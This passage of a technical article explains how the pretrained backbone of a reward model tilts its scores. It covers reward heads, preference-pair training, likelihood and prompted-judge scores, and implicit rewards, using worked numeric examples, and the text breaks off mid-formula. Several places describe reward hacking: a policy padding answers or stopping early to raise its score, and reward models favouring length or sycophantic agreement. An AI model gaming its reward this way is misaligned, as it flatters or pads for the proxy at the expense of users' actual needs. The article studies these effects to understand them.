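# How the pretrained backbone biases a reward model

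## How a reward model is built on a pretrained language model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train chat assistants. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model is trained on many such comparisons so that it can score answers no person has looked at.

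Developers usually build a reward model by retraining an existing language model, the backbone, on the judgments. The backbone's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) already reflect an enormous quantity of text, which may influence the reward model's scores. An inherited bias is a systematic skew in those scores that comes from the backbone and not from the judgments. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, reported that reward models built on Meta's Llama rank words about personal achievement higher, and words about human relationships lower, than reward models built on Google's Gemma. They knew of no earlier study of how a backbone biases the reward model built on it.

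Modern reward models depend on a pretrained backbone, which the word-overlap scores used before them did not need. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts how researchers in the 2010s trained text generators against scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much a text shares with a reference text. The generators learned to produce clumsy text that scored well. Christiano and colleagues introduced learning from human feedback for games and robotics in 2017, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summaries in 2020, and OpenAI's InstructGPT extended it to general instructions in 2022. Judging arbitrary answers takes broad competence in language, which is the reason *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) gives for always starting from a pretrained model.

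### Tokens, pretraining and instruction tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text, much of it from the web.

Multiplying the next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of that product, which is the same as a sum:

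$$\log P(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. If a model gives the three tokens of a short reply the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the reply has probability 0.0125 and log-likelihood −4.38. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, here exp(4.38 / 3), or about 4.3, which is equivalent to choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens at each step. Low perplexity means predictable text. Each further token nearly always adds a negative term, so log-likelihood falls as a text grows. Perplexity averages over length, so the two can rank the same pair of answers differently. Researchers used both to evaluate generated text before anyone proposed language-model probabilities as rewards, and Gehrmann criticizes the later work for not making this connection.

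A model that has only been pretrained continues text instead of answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which such a model might follow with "What is the capital of Germany?" because lists of questions are common in its training data. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of requests with good replies, so that it answers that the capital is Paris. This training uses the same loss function as pretraining but counts only the tokens of the reply, and special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

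### The reward head

Inside a language model, a long stack of layers turns the text so far into a hidden state, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers. One last layer, the language-modelling head, maps that vector to a score for each token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, a developer copies the backbone, throws this last layer away and puts a much smaller one in its place. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, write the result as

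$$r(q, x) = w \cdot h(q, x) + b$$

where $q$ is the prompt, $x$ the response, $h(q,x)$ the hidden state, $w$ a vector of weights of the same length as $h$, and $b$ a constant. This layer is the reward head. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the products. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the same exchange of a vocabulary-sized output layer for one that returns a scalar, and it remains the usual design.

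The hidden state normally comes from the end of the response. The model processes text from left to right, so only the hidden state at the end depends on the entire answer. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes a linear map applied at the end token, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also uses that token. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* instead pools the hidden states into one vector before the head.

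The head is tiny. For a backbone the size of Llama 3 8B it has about four thousand weights, against eight billion in the layers beneath. Whatever the head cannot find in the hidden state, it cannot reward. Developers differ in how far they let training change the layers below:

- *Skywork-Reward* (2024) starts the head from random values and trains 8- and 27-billion-parameter backbones for two passes over 80,000 preference pairs.
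- *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trains the head in full but changes the backbone through a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the existing weights.
- A model called GRM-llama3-8B-distill, as *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it, trains only the linear head, on a set of 700,000 preference pairs, and leaves the backbone as it was.

### Training on preference pairs

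The training data are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The loss function comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the response the rater chose and $y_r$ is the one the rater rejected. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the rater's choice, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$.

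If the reward model answers the question about France by giving 2.0 to "The capital of France is Paris" and 1.0 to the reply that asks about Germany, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that a rater chooses the first reply is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the first reply and 1.31 if the rater chose the other. Training adjusts all the trainable weights to lower the loss, and the size of the adjustment is proportional to one minus the probability given to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.27 for a gap of 1 and 0.05 for a gap of 3. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore soon have almost no influence. If a backbone's features separate the chosen from the rejected answers early on, the data will do little to replace those features with better ones.

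*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the procedure logistic regression on reward differences. It treats the reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons rather than a measuring instrument, and notes that the Bradley-Terry formula does not assume that human values are a single number. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score, such as the $b$ in the reward head, does not change it. If one reward model gives an answer a 4 and another gives it a 2, the scores therefore don't show which model rates the answer more highly. Comparisons between reward models have to use each model's ranking of the answers or the gaps between its scores.

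### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy, the language model whose answers the developer wants to improve, generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one, without any weights changing. The other main use is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm uses the reward model's scores to adjust the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

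Left alone, reinforcement learning would drive the policy toward whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting policy, and the training objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the frozen copy, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over responses drawn from the policy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average over the same responses of $\log(\pi / \pi_{\text{base}})$; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts against the penalty. The problem has an exact solution:

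$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\beta \, r(x,y)\big)$$

The best policy's probability for each response $y$ is the starting model's probability times the exponential of the scaled reward, divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all responses. Lambert proves this by rewriting the objective as a divergence between $\pi$ and this distribution, plus a term that does not involve $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. (Lambert's $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty, the inverse of the one here, so his formula has $r/\beta$ in the exponent.) Real training runs only approximate this optimum.

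Suppose the starting policy gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy gives them 0.77 and 0.23. With $\beta = 3$ it gives them 0.31 and 0.69, so the second answer becomes the more likely one. The same arithmetic applies to a bias. If the reward model adds 0.5 to one of two equally good answers because of its wording, then with $\beta = 2$ training multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by $e$, about 2.7, on every prompt where the bias appears.

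The formula depends on two language models, which need not be the same: the policy's starting point, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and the backbone of the reward model $r$. Christian and colleagues point out that earlier work on bias in this kind of training studied the effect of $\pi_{\text{base}}$ through the penalty term, and that correcting for it does not change the bias in the reward.

### Where a tilt in the scores can come from

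Raters are the most familiar source of bias. If the people who label the pairs prefer long answers, a reward model that favours length has correctly learned their preference. Lambert notes that in many popular preference datasets a leading language model, instead of a person, picks the preferred answers, and that models such as GPT-4 are known to favour long outputs and outputs that resemble their own. When the rater and the backbone come from the same model family, the rater's biases may be hard to tell from the backbone's.

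Preference training can give a reward model a bias that its raters did not have. A chosen answer may be longer, more confident and more accurate than the rejected one, and the label does not record which of these differences led the rater to choose it. Liu and colleagues build their method around this entanglement. How developers handle the data also matters, even when the labels stay the same. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When the developers shuffled these pairs in with the rest as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted.

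The backbone's effect can be isolated by holding the labels and training settings fixed and changing only the starting model, as Christian and colleagues did with Llama and Gemma. The labels, training settings and backbone still interact, however. If raters slightly prefer longer responses and the backbone's hidden state encodes length very clearly, the reward model could develop a strong bias toward length that neither factor would produce alone.

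The backbone can affect the scores by making some properties of the answer easier to read from its hidden state than others. The reward head is linear, so it can use a property directly only if that property corresponds to some direction in the hidden state. In GRM-llama3-8B-distill, the layers below the head stay fixed, so the head can use only the directions the backbone already provides. When training also updates the lower layers, they can in principle construct a missing feature, but using an existing one is usually an easier way to lower the loss.

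The starting weights also matter, because reward-model training is likely to leave them close to where they began. Lambert says most developers make only one pass over the preference data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is also low. *Skywork-Reward* uses 2 × 10⁻⁶ for its 8-billion-parameter model, while Lambert reports a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for pretraining OLMo 2, an openly documented language model. The pretraining rate is 150 times higher, though the models differ. In Christian and colleagues' experiment, the difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start, which is consistent with training changing the weights only a little.

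A reward model can score any text, but the labels constrain it only on the kinds of text in the preference set, which has perhaps 80,000 pairs. Pretraining data exceed preference data by many orders of magnitude. For a topic or style that no pair resembles, the score comes from the backbone's pretrained weights and any side effects of preference training on other text.

### What "backbone" usually means

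Developers mostly build reward models from instruction-tuned models, although the word "pretrained" and the titles of papers suggest a model straight from pretraining. InstructGPT's reward model started from the instruction-tuned checkpoint. *Skywork-Reward* uses the instruction-tuned releases of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which it calls "existing aligned models", and *HelpSteer3-Preference* uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The trained reward models in Christian and colleagues' study also start from instruction-tuned versions.

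An instruction-tuned model may already have gone through several stages of training. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, was trained on about a million instruction examples, mostly synthetic and drawn from models such as GPT-4o, then on about a million preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A reward model built on the final version would inherit from all of these stages, including the preferences of earlier raters. A bias that seems to come from web text could instead come from those raters' labels.

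Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma assign to the same words. The two families differed in the same way in both versions, so at least part of that difference arose before instruction tuning. Without such a comparison, a difference between two reward models shows only that their instruction-tuned starting points differ.

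## Rewards from a language model with little or no preference training

A language model can score answers before anyone labels a preference pair. Any bias in these scores comes from the model's earlier training or from the way the developer turns the model into a scorer, so the scores show the backbone's contribution with little influence from preference labels. The scores also matter in practice because many developers train reward models on data labelled by language models.

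### Likelihood as a score

The simplest score is the probability that the model assigns to a response given the prompt, which does not directly measure whether the response is right. Log-likelihood adds up over the tokens and perplexity averages over them, so the two can rank responses of different lengths in opposite orders. For example, a response of ten tokens with probability 0.5 each has a log-likelihood of −6.9 and a perplexity of 2.0, while a response of forty tokens with probability 0.7 each has a log-likelihood of −14.3 and a perplexity of 1.43. Log-likelihood ranks the short response first, and perplexity, where lower is better, ranks the long one first.

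Perplexity also improves when a response gains predictable filler. Adding twenty tokens of stock phrasing, each with probability 0.9, to the ten-token response lowers its log-likelihood from −6.9 to −9.0, but its perplexity drops from 2.0 to 1.35. A policy could therefore raise its reward by padding its answers if it trains on perplexity, or by stopping early if it trains on summed log-likelihood.

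Likelihood carries some information about quality, since garbled or off-topic text is usually improbable. In their 2020 work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that their trained reward model predicted raters' choices better than a log-probability baseline did.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, ran a much broader comparison on open-ended requests, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They took 50 requests that resemble what users send to chatbots, chose 15 varied responses to each from the output of many language models, and had 25 people rate every response from 1 to 5. They then correlated the average rating of the 750 responses with several automatic scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Negative perplexity, averaged over 56 language models, reached 0.361. Six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a standard benchmark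 of preference pairs, averaged 0.330. Language models prompted to act as judges averaged 0.305. (The paper calls the coefficient Pearson's in some places and Spearman's in others.)

Perplexity, a score with no preference training of its own, beats the reward models on average only because one of them, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, reached just 0.08. The other five average 0.38, slightly above perplexity. The highest individual score, 0.46, came from a reward model in the Tülu 3 family, while the best of the 56 language models reached 0.40.

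Pooling 50 prompts may also put the reward models at a disadvantage. The Bradley-Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can add a different constant to its scores for each prompt without changing the loss. These constants lower a correlation across prompts even when the ranking within every prompt is good. Jiang and colleagues standardized the reward scores, but that removes the constants only if they standardized each prompt's scores separately.

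The size of the language model made little difference. Qwen2.5 reached 0.35 with half a billion parameters and 0.38 with 72 billion; Llama 3.2 1B reached 0.36 and Llama 3.1 70B 0.37. A half-billion-parameter model evaluates most things poorly, so likelihood is probably picking up something simple here, perhaps fluency or a conventional format. The 0.361 does not measure what pretraining alone provides, because nearly all the models were instruction-tuned and some, such as the Tülu 3 models, had already had preference training.

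Likelihood did worst on responses that divided the raters. Jiang and colleagues ranked the responses by the entropy of their 25 ratings, which measures how evenly the ratings spread over the scale, and repeated the comparison on those with the highest entropy. Among the top 120, perplexity correlated with the average rating at 0.17 and the reward models at 0.29. Among the top 90, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.23. Both were slightly negative among the top 30, but with so few responses chance alone moves a correlation by about 0.2 in either direction. On the top 120, perplexity did worse than the reward models under five of the six measures of disagreement they tried. Under the sixth, which corrects for chance agreement, perplexity did better, at 0.29 against 0.23.

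When they instead removed responses with unusually high or low ratings, leaving 598, the average correlation for the six reward models fell from 0.33 to 0.21, and the correlation for perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.36 to 0.27. Some of this drop is automatic, since correlations shrink when ratings vary less.

In the same study, Jiang and colleagues drew 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 language models. The 1,250 responses fell into two main clusters, a large one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. Because a model gives high probability to the text it produces often, a likelihood reward from almost any of these models would probably rank another river metaphor above a new one. Changing the backbone would do little to reduce this bias, because models from different developers share it.

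### Asking the model for a verdict

A developer can also ask the model directly to judge a response. The input is the user's request and the response, followed by a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the model's probability that the next token is "Yes". To compare two responses, the developer labels them A and B, asks which is better, and reads the probabilities of "A" and "B". Gehrmann credits Bai and colleagues with introducing feedback from AI models as a reward in 2022. Their method, Constitutional AI, turned a language model's probabilities for the two options into labels for training a separate reward model, so the judging model's biases entered the reward model through the labels.

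A prompted score is closer to a reward head than it appears. The language-modelling head holds one vector of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and the model's score for a token is the product of that vector with the hidden state. It follows that

$$\log \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})} = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}) \cdot h$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at the end of the question and $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the two tokens' vectors. The right-hand side has the same form as a reward head with weights $w = u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}$. When "Yes" and "No" take up nearly all the probability, ranking by $P(\text{Yes})$ gives the same order. Nobody trained this direction to measure quality. It comes from pretraining and instruction tuning, in which the model learned when "Yes" tends to follow a question. Anything that makes "Yes" more likely raises the score,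 and that could include a confident tone or a familiar format as well as a correct answer.

The paired version is also sensitive to the order of the responses. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.70 when a response comes first, but gives "B" only 0.45 when the same response comes second. The log-odds in favour of the response are 0.85 in the first order and −0.20 in the second. Their average is 0.32, which corresponds to a probability of 0.58, and half their difference, 0.52, is the advantage of coming first. Averaging the log-odds over both orders removes that advantage if it is the same size in each, but it cannot remove a bias toward a property of the response itself, such as its length or its resemblance to the judge's own writing.

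The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o's ratings of the same responses correlated with the human averages at 0.43 when the prompt asked about overall quality and at 0.33 when it asked about helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. That difference of 0.10 is about as large as the whole range of perplexity results across 56 language models, roughly 0.32 to 0.40. Because the prompt alone can change the results this much, a comparison of backbones by prompted scores has to use the same prompt for each.

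Gehrmann also tested prompted models on SEAHORSE, a dataset of human judgments about summaries. The models received the same instructions as the human annotators and answered yes or no on whether the source article supports a summary. On 7,793 examples, their answers correlated with the human ones at between 0.42 and 0.50. A metric that other researchers had trained on this kind of data reached 0.59, but it had the advantage of training on labels from the same source. Gehrmann also cites another study that found the opposite result in a similar setting.

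The agreement between the prompted models is more relevant to inherited bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same answer in 89 percent of cases, while human annotators agreed with one another in only 73 percent. The prompted models matched the human label 70 to 74 percent of the time. If two judges each matched it 72 percent of the time and made their errors independently, they would agree on only about 60 percent of the examples. Models from competing companies therefore tend to disagree with the human labels on the same examples, and Gehrmann infers that they rely on similar features of the text. Noisy labels could account for some of this, since two models that are both right will both disagree with a mistaken label. Where the models do share errors, comparing one judge model with another will not reveal them.

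### A reward head with few labels

A new reward head usually starts from random weights. For every possible draw $w$, the opposite draw $-w$ is equally likely and reverses the order of every pair of responses. Averaged over draws, an untrained head therefore picks the better response exactly half the time, however capable the backbone is.

Any one random draw of the head still has a bias. The gap between the scores of two responses is $w \cdot (h_1 - h_2)$, which tends to be larger when the backbone places their hidden states further apart. If long and short responses have very different hidden states, an untrained head will often sort responses partly by length, and whether it favors longer or shorter ones depends on the draw.

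Labels give the head a direction. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out what a single training step does when the backbone is frozen and only the head learns. After a step on a pair with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, the score of any other prompt and response $(\bar{x}, \bar{y})$ changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) = \eta \, g \, \big\langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \big\rangle$$

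where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is one minus the probability that the reward model currently gives to the rater's choice, and the angle brackets multiply two vectors number by number and add up the products. A new response gains if its hidden state resembles that of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one. Its wording has no effect except through the hidden state.

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, the first tracking length and the second accuracy. The chosen response has hidden state (3, 1) and the rejected one (1, 0). The difference is (2, 1), so training on this pair moves a head that starts at zero to weights in the ratio of two to one in favour of length. A long inaccurate answer at (3, 0) now scores twice as high as a short accurate one at (1, 1). Even if the rater chose the first response entirely for its accuracy, the head favours length because the backbone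 represents the difference in length with a larger number.

More steps don't remove this preference for large differences. When a linear head can order all the training pairs correctly, continued training turns it toward the max-margin separator, which is the smallest set of weights that scores every chosen response at least one point above its rejected partner:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \langle u,\, h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \rangle \ge 1 \text{ for every training pair}$$

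Minimizing the weights favours properties that the backbone represents with large numbers, because a small weight on such a property is enough to create a one-point gap. In the example, $u^*$ is (0.4, 0.2), which still puts twice as much weight on length as on accuracy.

The formula for a single step also implies that a small label set can determine only part of the head, because every step moves the head along some difference $h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}$. With 80 pairs, the head can move in at most 80 independent directions, out of about 4,000 for a backbone the size of Llama 3 8B. The head keeps its random starting values in the remaining directions unless the developer starts it at zero or shrinks the weights during training.

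Eighty preference pairs can be enough to learn a distinction that the backbone represents clearly. Razin and colleagues took prompts from the Persona dataset that ask whether a language model agrees with a statement. They wrote four replies that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: never", and treated agreement as preferred. Using 80 prompts, they computed the max-margin separator from the hidden states of four small language models that had received no preference training for the task. They tested it on replies with different wording, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The separator ordered 100 percent of these pairs correctly on instruction-tuned backbones and about 97 percent on backbones that were only pretrained.

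So pretraining alone had already produced a direction for agreement that a few labels could pick out, at least in models of about one billion parameters. The task was easy, since the test used only two new agreeing and two new disagreeing phrases, and agreement is much simpler to recognize than helpfulness. The labels rewarded agreement on purpose, but a head will use the same direction, even if it is undesirable, when agreement merely happens to accompany the better answers in a small label set.

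### Output probabilities against a linear head

A developer can also train on preference pairs without adding a head. Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that every language model defines an implicit reward,

$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of its starting point, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Before training the two models are the same, the two logarithms cancel and every response scores 0. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss then raises the probability of chosen responses relative to the frozen copy and lowers that of rejected ones. Unlike raw likelihood, this reward starts without any preference at all, and its biases come from how the change in probability spreads from the training pairs to other text.

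Earlier work had found that implicit rewards usually rank new responses less accurately than reward heads do. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can assign high reward to correct answers without learning to produce them, which contradicts one proposed explanation for the gap, that implicit rewards have a harder task because the model must do both. An implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the probability of producing a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = \beta$ this factor is at most about 2.7, so a model that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of answering correctly can learn to rank every correct response above every incorrect one while its chance of answering correctly stays below three in a billion.

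They checked this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding one is believed to be much harder than verifying one. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on 1,000 pairs of one valid and one invalid route. On 200 test pairs, the implicit reward was right 99.3 percent of the time and the reward head 98.0 percent. The model behind the implicit reward generated no valid routes.

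Their own explanation is that an implicit reward depends on the particular words of a response. Next-token probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of one word lowers those of its alternatives, including words that mean the same. Say a model gives "yes" and "certainly" a probability of 0.3 each at some point in a reply, and "no" and "nope" 0.2 each. Training on a pair that prefers "yes" to "no" adds 1 to the model's internal score for "yes" and subtracts 1 from its score for "no". The new probabilities are 0.59 for "yes", 0.22 for "certainly", 0.05 for "no" and 0.14 for "nope". With $\beta = 1$, the implicit reward is now +0.67 for "yes" and −1.33 for "no", but −0.33 for both "certainly" and "nope". The implicit reward therefore doesn't favor "certainly" over "nope", and it has fallen for "certainly" even though that word means the same as "yes".

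Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token responses on a frozen backbone. If training changes only the language-modelling head, the implicit reward ranks exactly half of all pairs of unseen tokens correctly, however long training lasts and however good the hidden states are. After enough training, a reward head on the same hidden states correctly ranks at least the pairs that the max-margin separator ranks correctly.

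With longer replies, implicit rewards can do worse than chance on reworded replies. On the Persona task, this time with all the weights trained, both kinds of reward model ordered the original replies perfectly. On the reworded replies, the reward heads were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2 percent of the time. The mathematics for longer replies allows for this, because a training step can lower the reward of a reply that resembles the chosen one but uses different words. This is most likely when the words could replace each other in the same context.

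Realistic data gave smaller differences. Razin and colleagues trained reward models from six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with three random seeds each. The training sets were small, with either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat preferences, or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the chat test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning. The table gives the average percentage of test pairs that each kind of score ordered correctly. The last column is for the prompted probability of "Yes" after training on the same pairs.

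| Training pairs | Test pairs | Reward head | Implicit reward | Trained "Yes" probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chat | Chat | 75.2 | 64.6 | 71.4 |
| 2,000 chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 66.7 |
| 2,000 chat | Chat, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| 2,000 chat | Chat, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 67.2 |
| 2,000 chat | RewardBench math | 51.3 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| 2,000 chat | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 56.5 |
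| 2,000 chat | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 78.6 |
| 1,000 math | RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| 1,000 math | RewardBench math | 98.8 | 51.5 | 91.8 |
| 1,000 math | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 | 64.5 |
| 1,000 math | Chat | 48.7 | 47.5 | 54.0 |

Each test set has only 200 pairs, so a different sample of pairs could change an accuracy of 65 percent by three or four points. The gap between the reward head and the implicit reward is within that range on French chat, but it is about ten points on ordinary and paraphrased chat. On ordinary chat, the head was more accurate than the implicit reward for every backbone and every seed.

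The results on other subjects favour the implicit reward. After training on chat, it ordered 74 percent of the RewardBench math pairs correctly while the reward head was near chance, and it was also ahead on code. The implicit reward did much better on RewardBench math after training on chat than after training on mathematics, where it fell to 51.5 percent. In training on RewardMATH solutions, it presumably learned wording that the RewardBench solutions don't share. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards do better on unfamiliar subjects. Using Llama 3.1 8B as the backbone, they ruled out two possible causes of the overall pattern, which stayed the same when they dropped the frozen reference model from the implicit reward and also when the reward head read the average of the hidden states over the whole response.

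These results measure accuracy, not bias, but they suggest that the method of computing a score affects which of the backbone's biases influence it. A reward head scores a new response based on the responses that the backbone represents as similar, so its bias depends on how the hidden states are arranged. The bias of an implicit reward also depends on which words the backbone treats as alternatives. The two kinds of reward model may therefore score style differently even when they are trained from the same backbone on the same pairs.

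The "Yes" probability behaves like a reward head, although it is also an output probability of the language model. It kept most of its accuracy on paraphrases and on RewardBench math after training on RewardMATH. After training on chat, it was at chance on RewardBench math and only somewhat above chance on RewardMATH, much like the reward head. The log-odds formula explains this, because the score is a linear function of the hidden state after the model has read the whole response. The words of the response are part of the input, and the model never has to make them more or less probable.

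Unlike a new reward head, the "Yes" score starts from a direction that earlier training has already shaped. That may be why, after training on mathematics alone, it still ordered 53 to 55 percent of the chat pairs correctly across the English, paraphrased, French and Spanish versions, compared with 47 to 49 percent for the reward head. The advantage is small, and the four tests use versions of the same 200 pairs, so they amount to little more than one test.

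## Why the same preference labels can produce different reward models

Many reward functions fit any finite set of preference pairs, so the problem is underdetermined. Two functions can order every training pair correctly, give each pair the same probability, and still rank new responses differently. Some differences between functions are harmless, such as a constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt. Harmful differences arise when properties such as length and accuracy are correlated in the data, because rewarding either one, or any mixture of the two, fits the labels. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls this problem reward confusion, where limited preference data cannot separate the true reward function from incorrect alternatives.

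*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that preference data usually contains such overlap. For instance, longer responses are overrepresented among the chosen ones, and annotators systematically reward sycophantic replies, which flatter users or agree with what they already think. Because several reward functions fit the same labels, the training procedure determines which one the model learns, and the result depends partly on the backbone.

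### Two backbones, one set of labels

Suppose responses differ only in quality $q$ and warmth $m$, and in every training pair the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one on both. Backbone A represents a response as $(q, 3m)$ and backbone B represents it as $(3q, m)$. Both representations contain the same information, but they scale the two features differently. Assume the backbone is frozen, the reward head is linear and starts at zero, and training uses plain gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss.

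Each training step moves the head along the difference in hidden states, which is $(1, 3)$ for A and $(3, 1)$ for B, so after the first steps the rewards are

$$r_A = c\,(1 \cdot q + 3 \cdot 3m) = c\,(q + 9m), \qquad r_B = c\,(3 \cdot 3q + 1 \cdot m) = c\,(9q + m)$$

where $c$ is a positive number that grows with training. The factor of 3 enters twice, because the larger number earns the larger weight and the weight then multiplies the larger number. Now compare a curt, accurate reply with quality 2 and warmth 0 to a friendly, weaker one with quality 1 and warmth 1. The first reward model scores them $2c$ and $10c$ and puts the friendly reply on top. The second scores them $18c$ and $10c$ and puts the accurate reply on top.

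Adding more pairs of the same kind never resolves the disagreement. Every new pair has the same hidden-state difference as the old ones, so training increases $c$ without changing the nine-to-one ratio. Both reward models also give every training pair a gap of $10c$, so they have the same loss at every step and the same accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source. A developer could not tell the models apart by testing them on such pairs.

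The two models learn the same reward if the data also includes pairs in which the chosen response is better by 1 in quality but worse by 1 in warmth. For A, the max-margin separator is then the smallest head with $w_1 + 3w_2 \ge 1$ and $w_1 - 3w_2 \ge 1$, which is $(1, 0)$. For B it is $(\tfrac{1}{3}, 0)$. Both rewards are exactly $q$. If the raters had cared about warmth instead, pairs in which they chose the warmer but weaker response would have made both rewards $m$.

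The result also holds when raters disagree. Suppose they choose the response that is better in both quality and warmth 90 percent of the time, and choose quality over warmth 70 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the score gaps equal the log-odds of these choices, 2.20 and 0.85. The only reward of the form $aq + bm$ that produces both gaps is $1.52q + 0.67m$, and both backbones reach it. Without the separating pairs, the only constraint is $a + b = 2.20$, and A ends at $0.22q + 1.98m$ while B ends at $1.98q + 0.22m$.

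How soon a few separating pairs take effect still depends on the backbone. If one pair in ten sets quality against warmth, the first step gives A a reward proportional to $q + 7.2m$, which orders those pairs wrongly. The rare pairs can correct this only after the head fits the common pairs well enough for the common pairs' influence to fade. B starts at $9q + 0.8m$ and orders both kinds correctly from the first step. Developers who make a single pass over the data at a low learning rate may stop before A learns to order the rare pairs correctly.

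The size of the effect depends on the example's assumptions. Most developers train with optimizers from the Adam family, which scale each weight's update by the size of its recent gradients. Such an optimizer would move both weights equally, making the rewards proportional to $q + 3m$ and $3q + m$. This tilt is smaller, but training on more pairs still would not remove it. Standardizing the two numbers in the hidden state would. However, real hidden states spread thousands of properties over overlapping directions, and nobody has a list of the properties to standardize.

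Freezing the features is the least realistic assumption, since most developers train the lower layers too. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, work out what happens in a network simple enough to solve, where each input feature has one weight in a first layer and one in a second. They pretrain it on one task and then fine-tune it on another. Among all the solutions that fit the fine-tuning data, training finds the one with the smallest total penalty, and the penalty for giving feature $d$ a small coefficient $z$ is about

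$$\frac{z^2}{2\sqrt{k_d}}$$

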